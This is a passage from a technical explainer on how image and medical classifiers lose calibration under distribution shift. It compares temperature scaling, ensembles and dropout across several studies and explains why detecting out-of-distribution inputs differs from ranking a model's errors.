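The network's confidence falls with the blur, but by far too little. A temperature of 1.5 would have stayed right only if the margin had shrunk to about 0.9. Scaling still helps in this example, cutting the gap on blurred images from 0.27 to 0.18. A temperature of 3.9 closes the gap on blurred images but makes the network badly underconfident on clean ones, so no single temperature works for both.

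### Overconfidence far from the training data

Margins can also grow as inputs become less like the training data. Many image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually crosses the last boundary between regions, and from then on the margin changes at a constant rate.

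Suppose the margin between two classes is 0.5 + 0.3t at distance t along this line. The confidence is then 0.69 at t = 1, 0.97 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 30. The confidence approaches 1 whatever the input looks like, unless the leading logits grow at exactly the same rate. A temperature of 1.5 only delays this, and the confidence then reaches 0.97 at about t = 16 instead of t = 10.

Photographs can't go arbitrarily far in this sense, because pixel values have a maximum and blur makes them less extreme. The argument therefore doesn't imply that confidence rises with blur, but it does show that a network doesn't necessarily become unsure when an input is far from its training data. When Ovadia and colleagues gave images of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, most of the methods they tested produced high-confidence predictions.

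### Eighty distortions and seven methods

The main experiments by Ovadia and colleagues use images that still belong to a known class. They trained residual networks, a common kind of convolutional network, with 20 layers for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, and tested them on the 16 types of corruption at five severities. They also trained a network on 37 million examples to predict clicks on online advertisements. To create a shift in this data, they replaced categorical features with random ones at a rate they could gradually increase.

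The study compared plain softmax confidence with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. It also tested dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer.

On both image datasets, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption grew more severe. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE over all the shifted versions of each test set.

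| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |

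On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cuts the lower quartile of ECE by 61% but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet, the reductions are 46% and 21%. These quartiles rank the dataset versions by ECE rather than by severity, but the versions with the highest ECE are probably mostly the severe ones. If so, temperature scaling keeps helping as the shift grows but removes a smaller share of the error, as one would expect from a fixed temperature.

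In this study, temperature scaling improved calibration on shifted images, but a large error remained. People often cite the study as showing that temperature scaling fails under shift, which is true for images only in the sense of that remaining error. On ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse. This can happen if a network is underconfident on the held-out data, because the fitted temperature is then below 1 and raises the network's confidence.

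Ensembles had the lowest ECE on heavily corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 they had no advantage over temperature scaling under mild corruption, where the lower quartile of ECE was 0.031 for ensembles and 0.022 for temperature scaling. To check whether ensembles do better only because they are bigger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium to high severity. Ensembles of five networks achieved most of the gain.

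Calibration also depends on where the randomness enters a network. Dropout throughout the network gave a median ECE of 0.034 on CIFAR-10, but dropout only before the last layer gave 0.136, slightly worse than the plain network. If corruption damages the features that earlier layers compute, and only the last layer varies, every forward pass uses the same damaged features.

Ensembles weren't the best on every task. On ad clicks, their ECE ranked in the middle, and dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical features were random. On rotated and displaced digits, variational inference had the worst accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. But Ovadia and colleagues found variational inference hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet, so the digit results were a poor guide to the other tasks.

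They also concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. An engineer who picks a method by its ECE on held-out midday images may pick the wrong one for images taken at dusk.

### Newer architectures

Ovadia and colleagues had kept the architecture fixed for each task and varied the method for estimating uncertainty. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment to compare architectures instead, using 180 models from 16 families. Two of the families don't use convolutions: the Vision Transformer, which processes images with an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which is built entirely from fully connected layers.

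On ImageNet-C, ECE generally rose with corruption severity, as before, but it rose more slowly for the two non-convolutional families, with or without temperature scaling. On clean images, larger models in most families were slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling, but on heavily corrupted images they were better calibrated than smaller ones.

For the best model families, calibration decayed so slowly that Minderer and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy the bigger practical concern. They compared two clean-image classifiers from one family, where one had an error rate 0.08 lower and the other an ECE 0.009 lower. When a system could abstain for a fixed penalty, the more accurate classifier had the lower total penalty at any abstention rate up to 70%.

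They also found that, across architectures, the models that were best calibrated on clean images tended to be best calibrated on shifted ones. This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, possibly because the two studies varied different things. Temperature scaling can lower a network's ECE on clean images without changing how its features respond to blur, whereas a new architecture may change both. Clean calibration may therefore help in choosing between architectures but not between corrections.

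The reason for the advantage remains unclear, but more training data doesn't seem to account for it. One convolutional network had an ECE of 0.0185 on clean images after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture explains the advantage.

These results also depend on ECE, which is a biased measure. Sampling noise inflates ECE most when accuracy is near 50%, and corruption can push an accurate model towards that level. On clean images, changing the number of bins reversed the relation between ECE and classification error among models of one family. The comparison between model families is more reliable than any single ECE value, because the Brier score and log loss gave similar results.

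### Satellite images under cloud

Not all recent models are well calibrated under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models, which are large networks pretrained once and then adapted to many tasks, on satellite and aerial images. They used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept the encoders frozen and trained a linear classifier on top of each, for four classification datasets.

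They then added synthetic clouds with shadows, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five severities. The clouds cover about 20% of the pixels at severity 1 and the whole image at severity 5. The table gives the average ECE for each group of pretrained encoders.

| Corruption and pretraining | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
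| Cloud, photographs | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Noise, satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Noise, photographs | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Blur, satellite or aerial | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Blur, photographs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The average accuracy of all 16 models fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at cloud severity 3 and 15% at severity 5, and almost every model became overconfident. At severity 3, their average ECE was about 0.35, so if overconfidence accounts for nearly all of that, their average confidence was still around 69%. As in the example with a fixed temperature, confidence fell much less than accuracy did.

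The encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than those pretrained on photographs at every severity of every corruption, even though the two groups were equally well calibrated on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues tentatively attribute this to corruption rearranging the satellite and aerial encoders' features less. The similarity between the arrangements before and after corruption, which equals 1 if nothing changes, averaged 0.82 for that group and 0.61 for the photograph group. If an encoder's features barely change when clouds appear, the classifier receives almost the same input and returns almost the same confidence, even though the features have lost the information it needs.

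The evidence for this is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, doesn't fit the pattern. Its features are nearly as rigid as its group's average, but it made the fewest overconfident errors of any encoder. The groups also differ in architecture and training. Pretraining on photographs often includes deliberately blurred and recoloured images, which might be enough to explain the gap.

### Why the remedies did so little

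Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images and kept it unchanged for the cloudy images. At severity 3, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 in the satellite and aerial group, and from 0.241 to 0.251 in the photograph group.

These averages combine increases and decreases in ECE. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of one encoder, Prithvi, by 0.066 and raised that of another, Swin-Tiny, by 0.069. Swin-Tiny had the worst calibration of all 16 encoders on clean images, with an ECE of 0.064, but the best at cloud severity 3, with 0.09. The most likely explanation is that its classifier was underconfident on clean images, so its low confidence became roughly right as clouds reduced its accuracy. A temperature fitted on clean images would then have raised its confidence too high for cloudy ones. If so, whether temperature scaling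 helps under cloud depends on whether the classifier was overconfident or underconfident on clean images.

Ensembles of five linear classifiers improved calibration partially and unevenly. For the OLMo-Base encoder, they lowered ECE by 0.093 at cloud severity 3 and by 0.182 at severity 5. For the Prithvi encoder, they lowered it by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. These ensembles are weaker than those of Ovadia and colleagues, who trained whole networks separately. Five classifiers that share one frozen encoder can differ in how they use its features, but the features themselves are the same for all five. Last-layer dropout has the same limitation.

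The team also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents its uncertainty as a distribution over possible functions. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but it raised ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. In the two-class example, a temperature of 3.9 similarly improves calibration under shift but worsens it on unshifted data.

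Lehmann and colleagues found that discarding the least confident 10% of predictions stopped improving accuracy as severity rose. Abstaining this way can help even when the probabilities are wrong, as long as they still rank errors well enough. The benefit disappeared partly because discarding 10% removes only a small share of the errors when accuracy is low. At 15% accuracy, even a perfect ranking would raise accuracy only to 17%.

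Their other measure, which is more informative, is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, so lower is better. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5. At the average accuracies they report, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28, respectively. Error ranking therefore got much worse under cloud but probably remained better than chance, which makes their conclusion that confidence-based abstention fails somewhat too strong.

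### Does a good choice on clean data stay good?

Lehmann and colleagues also checked whether the encoders with the lowest ECE on clean images still had the lowest ECE under cloud. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the rankings on clean images and at cloud severity 3 was 0.39 for accuracy but only 0.07 for ECE. The 16 encoders form 120 pairs, so a correlation of 0.07 means about 64 pairs kept their order and 56 swapped.

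This looks worse than what Minderer and colleagues found, but the clean ECEs differed little. All 16 lie between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, so sampling noise alone could reorder many of the encoders. The order was more stable once the differences had grown, with a correlation of 0.72 for ECE between severities 3 and 5. A test under moderate cloud would have been far more useful for choosing an encoder than a more careful test under clear skies.

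In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about calibration methods, using real shifts between medical datasets. They studied vision-language models, which match images with text, on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and tissue slides. For each model, they ranked seven methods by ECE on one dataset and again on another of the same type. Across 30 such comparisons, the Kendall correlation between the two rankings averaged about −0.06. It was negative in 17 comparisons and positive in 13, and none showed statistically significant agreement.

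With only seven methods, two rankings have to agree very closely to reach significance, so the lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself. An average this close to zero over 30 comparisons is stronger evidence, although the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same models and datasets. Choosing a method by its ECE on the original dataset seems to have worked about as well as choosing at random.

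### When confidence is too low

In all 12 settings for which *MVC-Bench* gives averages, models tuned without any calibration method had a higher ECE on the shifted data. For a version of CLIP that grades diabetic eye disease, accuracy fell from 68% to 52% and ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.151. Calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. On a new set of chest X-rays, the accuracy of MedCLIP, a medical relative of CLIP, rose from 66% to 79%, but its ECE also rose from 0.240 to 0.290, so someone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline in calibration.

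Sharifdeen and colleagues found that underconfidence was common in grading eye disease, while overconfidence was more prominent on tissue slides. They developed a training penalty that widens the margin between the correct class and the others, which raises confidence where it is too low. On the original datasets, the penalty gave the lowest ECE in 10 of the 12 settings. The exceptions were the two tissue-slide settings, where it increased ECE, for example from 0.070 to 0.099 for one model. On shifted data, it was the best method in only 4 of the 12 settings.

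*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same lead author, reports both kinds of error in a single model, CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the general part of that text with values learned from a few labelled images per class. After tuning, CLIP was underconfident on the classes used for tuning and overconfident on others.

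The tuning did not include these other classes, but their names are among the possible answers, so the model can still classify them correctly. Tuning reduced the margin between the top logits on the familiar classes and inflated it on the others. A single temperature can't correct both, because the familiar classes need higher confidence and the others need lower.

### Prediction intervals lose coverage too

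Networks that predict a quantity have a similar problem. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* tested five ways of producing 90% intervals, after adjusting each so that its intervals contained exactly 90% of the true values for held-out images. The simplest method puts the same margin on either side of every prediction. Like a fitted temperature, that margin stays fixed when the images change. The other methods can widen the interval for difficult images.

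One task was to count cells in synthetic microscope images. With no shift, all five methods had close to 90% coverage on the test set. When the training images contained only 50 to 150 cells and the test images contained 1 to 200, coverage fell to about 59% even for an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a variance. In a series of intermediate datasets, coverage fell step by step as the test range extended further beyond the training range.

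Coverage could be falling gradually because each extension of the test range adds more images with counts outside the familiar 50 to 150, where the intervals fail more often. Familiar counts make up about half of the full range. If the test images are spread evenly across the full range and coverage stays at 90% for familiar counts, it must be about 28% for the rest to give an average of 59%.

The ensemble's formula helps to explain why it doesn't notice. If member i predicts a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i², and μ̂ is the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is the average of

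(μ̂ − μ_i)² + σ_i²

Suppose five members of an ensemble predict 96, 98, 100, 102 and 104 cells, each with a standard deviation of 3. A single member's 90% interval is about ±4.9, and the spread of their predictions widens the ensemble's interval to ±6.8. But if the true count is 190 and all five were trained only on counts up to 150, they may all predict something near 150, and the ensemble's interval then stays narrow.

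On the six real-world datasets, no method reached 90% coverage. Coverage was highest, between 82% and 89%, for predicting wealth from satellite images of new African countries and measuring brain tumours in new scans. For measuring cell nuclei in tissue from other hospitals, most methods covered only 55% to 70%. Coverage was between 60% and 80% for the volume of a heart chamber, but this shift is closer to the cell-counting test than to a change in lighting. The networks were trained on hearts at the end of a contraction, when the chamber is small, and tested on hearts that had refilled, so they had to predict larger volumes than they had been trained on, as well as process different images.

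### Synthetic and natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions did identify the better architectures. Minderer and colleagues also tested their models on a newly collected ImageNet test set, on drawings and sculptures of ImageNet classes, and on photographs chosen because a residual network got them wrong. The models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet were also unbeaten on these datasets. The last dataset is a slightly unfair test, because residual networks are convolutional and other convolutional networks may do worse on these photographs than a transformer would.

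Synthetic corruption is a less reliable guide to the direction of the error. Under cloud, noise and blur, almost every satellite model became overconfident, whereas the medical models erred in both directions. Corruption removes information from an image, so accuracy nearly always falls, and confidence falls less. A new hospital may also have easier cases or a different share of sick patients, so accuracy can rise or fall.

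The size of the effect also differs. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date, on which foundation models for satellite images lost roughly 15% to 20% of their accuracy. A similar loss would take the 16 encoders from 84% to about 65% to 70%, which is close to their 66% accuracy at motion-blur severity 3. At that severity, the average ECE was 0.17 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.07 for the photograph group.

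That comparison is rough, because EarthShift uses different data and doesn't measure calibration, but it is consistent with the medical results, where the CLIP model that lost 16 points of accuracy had an ECE of 0.151. For an ordinary change of place or equipment, an ECE of 0.1 or 0.2 seems more realistic than the 0.4 to 0.7 that the satellite and aerial group reached under heavy cloud and noise.

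## Why is an unfamiliar input not the same thing as a wrong answer?

Under gradual shift, the inputs that look unfamiliar are often not the ones the model gets wrong. This matters because out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is usually meant to catch wrong answers. A model's confidence falls too slowly as a shift grows, so engineers often add a check that flags a prediction as unreliable if the image looks unlike the training images, however confident the model is.

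Whether an input is OOD depends only on the data. Two networks trained on the same midday drives face the same unfamiliar image at dusk, even if one labels it correctly and the other doesn't. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the network as well. Jaeger and colleagues describe these as two different labels: an outlier label that ignores the classifier, and a failure label that compares the classifier's prediction with the true class. All four combinations occur:

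| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A car in midday sun, labelled "car" | A pedestrian at midday, mostly hidden behind a van, labelled "car" |
| Unfamiliar input | An empty street at dusk, labelled "road" | A pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, labelled "road" |

OOD detection separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which are the rows of this table, while error ranking separates the columns, which are right and wrong answers. An OOD detector is scored as correct when it flags the empty street, which the network labelled correctly, and when it accepts as familiar the half-hidden pedestrian, which the network got wrong.

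An unfamiliar input that a classifier still labels correctly is easy to produce. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction didn't change, but the image's scores from two detectors, ViM and ReAct, dropped by 38% and 40% in a ranking against images of new classes.

### Perfect detection, poor error ranking

Suppose an uncertainty score is 1 for every shifted input and 0 for every clean one. Its OOD AUROC is 1.0, the best possible. We test it on 100 clean inputs, of which the model gets 10 wrong, and 100 shifted inputs, of which the model gets 50 wrong. Pairing each of the 60 wrong predictions with each of the 140 right ones gives 8,400 pairs. A pair is in the correct order if the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score, and a tie counts as half a pair in the correct order.

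| Wrong prediction on | Right prediction on | Pairs | Counted as correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| a shifted input | a clean input | 50 × 90 = 4,500 | 4,500 |
| a shifted input | a shifted input | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 1,250 |
| a clean input | a clean input | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 |
| a clean input | a shifted input | 10 × 50 = 500 | 0 |

The pooled error AUROC is fairly high, at 6,200 / 8,400 = 0.74, but the error AUROC within each group is 0.5 because every pair there is a tie. The score therefore doesn't help us decide which of the shifted predictions to trust.

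Now suppose a more robust model gets only 10 wrong in each group. The OOD AUROC is still 1.0, but the pooled error AUROC falls to 0.5. For any score that only reports whether an input is shifted,

error AUROC = 1/2 + (w − r) / 2

where w is the share of the wrong predictions that fall on shifted inputs and r is the same share for the right predictions. In the first case w is 50/60 and r is 50/140. For the robust model, both are one half. The result can also drop below 0.5 if a model does better on the new data, as the medical model MedCLIP did when its accuracy rose from 66% to 79% on a new set of chest X-rays. With equal numbers of old and new X-rays, a perfect detector of the new ones would have an error AUROC of 0.42 and would be worse than guessing at finding that model's mistakes.

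A model can also be well calibrated and still fail to detect shifted inputs. Suppose it makes 60% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.90 and 40% at 0.60, on both clean and shifted inputs. In each group, 90% of the higher-confidence predictions and 60% of the lower-confidence ones are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, so a user can take its confidence as the probability that a prediction is right. Its error AUROC is 0.71, both within each group and pooled. Its OOD AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, because its confidences have the same distribution in both groups.

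If a shift does lower accuracy, a calibrated model's confidence has to fall too, and this usually raises its OOD AUROC. Suppose only 20% of the shifted predictions are now at 0.90 and 80% are at 0.60, with the probabilities still correct. Accuracy on the shifted inputs is then 66% instead of 78%, and the OOD AUROC is 0.70. But a higher OOD AUROC is not always an improvement. Giving every clean input a confidence of 0.78 and every shifted input 0.66 would raise it to 1.0 and keep the model calibrated, but the error AUROC within each group would drop to 0.5, from 0.71 on the clean inputs and 0.61 on the shifted ones.

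### Where to draw the line

To act on a detector's score, a system needs a threshold above which it treats an input as out-of-distribution (OOD). New classes have a boundary to look for, since a horse either belongs to one of the network's classes or doesn't, but a gradual change such as fading light has none. Researchers therefore rely on conventions, which conflict. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies treat all covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, others treat them all as OOD, and more recent ones split them using their own definitions.

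*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 detection methods, formally defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Taken literally, this makes even a slight shift OOD. If every training image has the sun directly overhead, as in the CARLA-C driving images, then images with the sun 5° lower and the shadows slightly moved have no probability under the training distribution. Yet Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is a known class. By that criterion, a gradual shift never becomes OOD as long as the classes stay the same, whereas under the formal definition it is OOD from the first step. Neither criterion depends on when the network starts to fail.

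The scores don't show a natural break either. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports how well a generative model called CovariateFlow tells clean ImageNet images from corrupted ones. As contrast worsens from severity 1 to 5, its OOD AUROC rises gradually through 0.80, 0.83, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88. For fog it rises from 0.74 to 0.82, but for brightness it falls from 0.59 at severity 2 to 0.54 at severity 5.

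Any threshold on a gradual shift discards right answers or passes wrong ones, and usually does both. Suppose a network classifies 100 images at each of six stages, from clean to severity 5, and makes 5, 8, 12, 20, 35 and 50 errors. Even a detector that reads off the severity perfectly leaves these choices:

| Reject images from | Right answers discarded | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 | 375 | 5 |
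| Severity 3 | 195 | 25 |
| Severity 5 | 50 | 80 |
| Never | 0 | 130 |

Whether to hand an input over to a person depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a handover, and on how often the network is wrong. If a wrong answer is eight times as bad as a handover, handing over is better once the error rate exceeds 12.5%, which here means from severity 3. A network with half as many errors at every severity should hand over only from severity 4. The images are the same for both networks, so the right threshold can't be determined from the images alone.

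### Distant features and doubtful labels

So far we have assumed a perfect detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built from ordinary classifiers are unreliable even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data. Logit-based scores, such as one minus the confidence, measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to choose. Neither kind of score measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

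A common feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance. If f is the list of features for an input, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how features vary within classes, the score is

min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which the training features vary more. A step of 2 along a direction with variance 4 adds 1 to the score, while the same step along a direction with variance 0.25 adds 16.

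Detecting OOD inputs from a network's features only works if the network has learned features on which the new inputs differ from the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it images of dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

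To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly, and they treat its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as an error that no feature-based score can remove. That claim is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better. But a real detector has no labelled OOD examples, so the oracle still has an advantage over it.

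Another part of the error comes from features that are irrelevant to the shift. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions that worked best for detecting a given OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most with one dataset made detection worse on two others, so an engineer would have to know the shift in advance to choose the right directions.

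Logit-based scores also fail in some cases. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and the models were much less certain on these than on other familiar images. The OOD AUROC between such photographs and images of new classes was only around 0.6. This is a failure for OOD detection, but it may be correct behaviour for error ranking, because a model that has to choose one label for several objects is more likely to choose one that the test counts as wrong. High confidence on unfamiliar images is harmful for both purposes. The models were as confident on images of striped textures, which match no ImageNet class, as on familiar photographs. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, plain confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 models and three datasets.

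### Ensembles, scale and outlier exposure

Many researchers hope that ensembles and other ways of representing epistemic uncertainty will improve OOD detection, because models that fit the training data equally well may disagree on other inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty is about which model is correct, so it vanishes with enough training data, while unfamiliar inputs remain. They trained a linear layer on fixed image features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented the uncertainty in its weights by a Gaussian distribution. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a single model.

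This is weaker evidence against deep ensembles than it sounds. A linear layer has few parameters to fit, and its behaviour near the training images determines its behaviour far from them. Large networks have more freedom to agree on the training images and disagree elsewhere, so their uncertainty elsewhere could persist as the training data grows, as it does in Young's example of the hidden bit. The experiment with the linear layer therefore doesn't show whether more data would remove the disagreement between networks trained separately from the start.

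Larger models and more data help, but slowly. On images from new classes, the share that passed the 95% threshold fell from 77% for a ResNet-50 to 56% for the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with that model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Some of the gains from pretraining may also come from making more classes familiar. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "new" test classes came.

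Outlier exposure shows that training a network to detect new classes can make it less accurate under gradual shift. The method adds images from other classes during training and penalises the network unless it spreads its probabilities for them evenly over the known classes. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier got better at detecting new classes on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits. But its accuracy on covariate-shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%.

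Adding an "anything else" class worked only for inputs that resembled the class's training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then classified bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They advise choosing deliberately between detecting a shift and generalising to it. Designers build image networks to give the same prediction despite small changes in an object's position or appearance, so a good network's output is a poor way to detect those changes.

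### When detection is the right task

Under new-class shift, however, every available answer is wrong, so every unfamiliar input gets a wrong answer. If the 100 shifted inputs in the worked example had all come from new classes, a perfect detector would have had an error AUROC of 0.95, missing only the 10 errors on clean inputs. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point out that finding new classes is also useful in itself for systems that keep learning. A wildlife camera that photographs an unknown species should flag the image for labelling, however accurate its classifier is on known species.

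Even when an input belongs to a new class, the model's answer may not be clearly wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky imagine a model that learned only "dog" and "vehicle" and then receives a picture of a cat. The model may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and "animal" would be a correct answer. For this reason, when building their dataset, they removed classes that could pass as broader or narrower versions of a known one, and spent 20 hours selecting by hand classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones. The dataset has 31,807 images from 637 new classes.

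Stopping whenever an input is flagged as unfamiliar can also be prudent when nobody knows how a model performs under a shift. Calculating when to hand over at severity 3 or 4 required an error rate for each stage, and an operator whose model has never been tested in freezing fog doesn't have one. Stopping in fog discards some right answers, but the operator can't tell how many, and the wrong ones may have serious consequences.

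In both situations, a detector can screen inputs before they reach the classifier, and the classifier's confidence can then rank the ones that pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs come from new classes, and the classifier gets 90 of the other 900 wrong. Without the detector, 190 answers are wrong. If the detector rejects 80 new-class inputs and 40 known-class inputs, 4 of which would have been misclassified, 106 of the remaining 880 answers are wrong. Of these, 86 are mistakes on known classes, which only a good error ranking can find.

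The gate has to be selective about what it stops, and current detectors don't seem to be. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared photographs of new classes with drawings and other renditions of known classes, matching subsets of each by distance from ImageNet. At similar distances, recent detectors responded more strongly to the renditions. A gate that uses these detectors would reject a recognisable drawing of a dog more readily than a photograph of something the classifier has no label for.

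### Joint formulations

Several researchers have tried to combine detection with finding errors. The most explicit version is selective classification with OOD detection, in which one rule rejects both unfamiliar inputs and familiar ones that the model would probably get wrong. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for it. Let a be the cost of rejecting a familiar input and b the cost of accepting an OOD one. The rule rejects an input x if

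(1 − a − b) × (1 − max_y p_in(y | x)) + b × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > a

Here p_in(y | x) is the true probability of label y for familiar data, and p_out(x) / p_in(x) is how many times as likely the input is under the OOD distribution as under the familiar one. The rule depends only on the confidence if b is 0, and only on the ratio if a and b add up to 1. When a and b are both 0.1, the rule rejects a prediction at 95% confidence once the ratio exceeds 0.6, and even a prediction that is certain for familiar data once the ratio exceeds 1.

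The ratio is necessary for new classes because softmax probabilities leave out the unknown class. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of showing something unknown, a 9% chance of showing a cat and a 1% chance of showing a dog. A cat-and-dog classifier divides all its probability between the two, so its confidence in "cat" is 90%. No fixed threshold on confidence can recover the probability of the unknown class.

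Whether this meets the objection depends on whether blurred images belong to the OOD distribution or the familiar one. If they belong to the OOD distribution, the objective applies the same penalty to every blurred image the system accepts, whether the answer is right or wrong. The robust model that answers 90 of 100 shifted inputs correctly would be penalized for all 100. If blurred images belong to the familiar distribution, the objective penalizes only errors, as it should, but the rule then needs correct label probabilities on blurred images, which is again the problem of calibration under shift. Narasimhan and colleagues tested their method on house numbers, textures, scenes and similar images, where the penalty makes sense because nearly all of them lie outside the known classes.

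The method also depends on its detector. In one set of tests on CIFAR-100, combining confidence with a feature-based detection score lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.318 to 0.204 when the OOD images were house numbers, but raised it from 0.350 to 0.461 when they were textures.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, so a detector must accept them and reject only new classes. For a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the in-distribution images then include digits from house numbers and postal codes, while the new classes include letters from notMNIST. When only MNIST digits counted as in-distribution, the energy score, a popular logit-based score, distinguished them from the letters with an OOD AUROC of 0.997. Including the shifted digits reduced its AUROC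 to 0.255, far below chance, because they usually scored as more unfamiliar than the letters.

Yang, Zhou and Liu also built a score using only the averages and spreads of first-layer features, which capture an image's style and hardly any of its content. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 on the traditional version of the letter test, so a detector can evidently score well there without recognising a new class. To cancel the influence of style, they divided the probability of the network's final features by that of the style features, which raised the AUROC on the full-spectrum letter test to 0.967.

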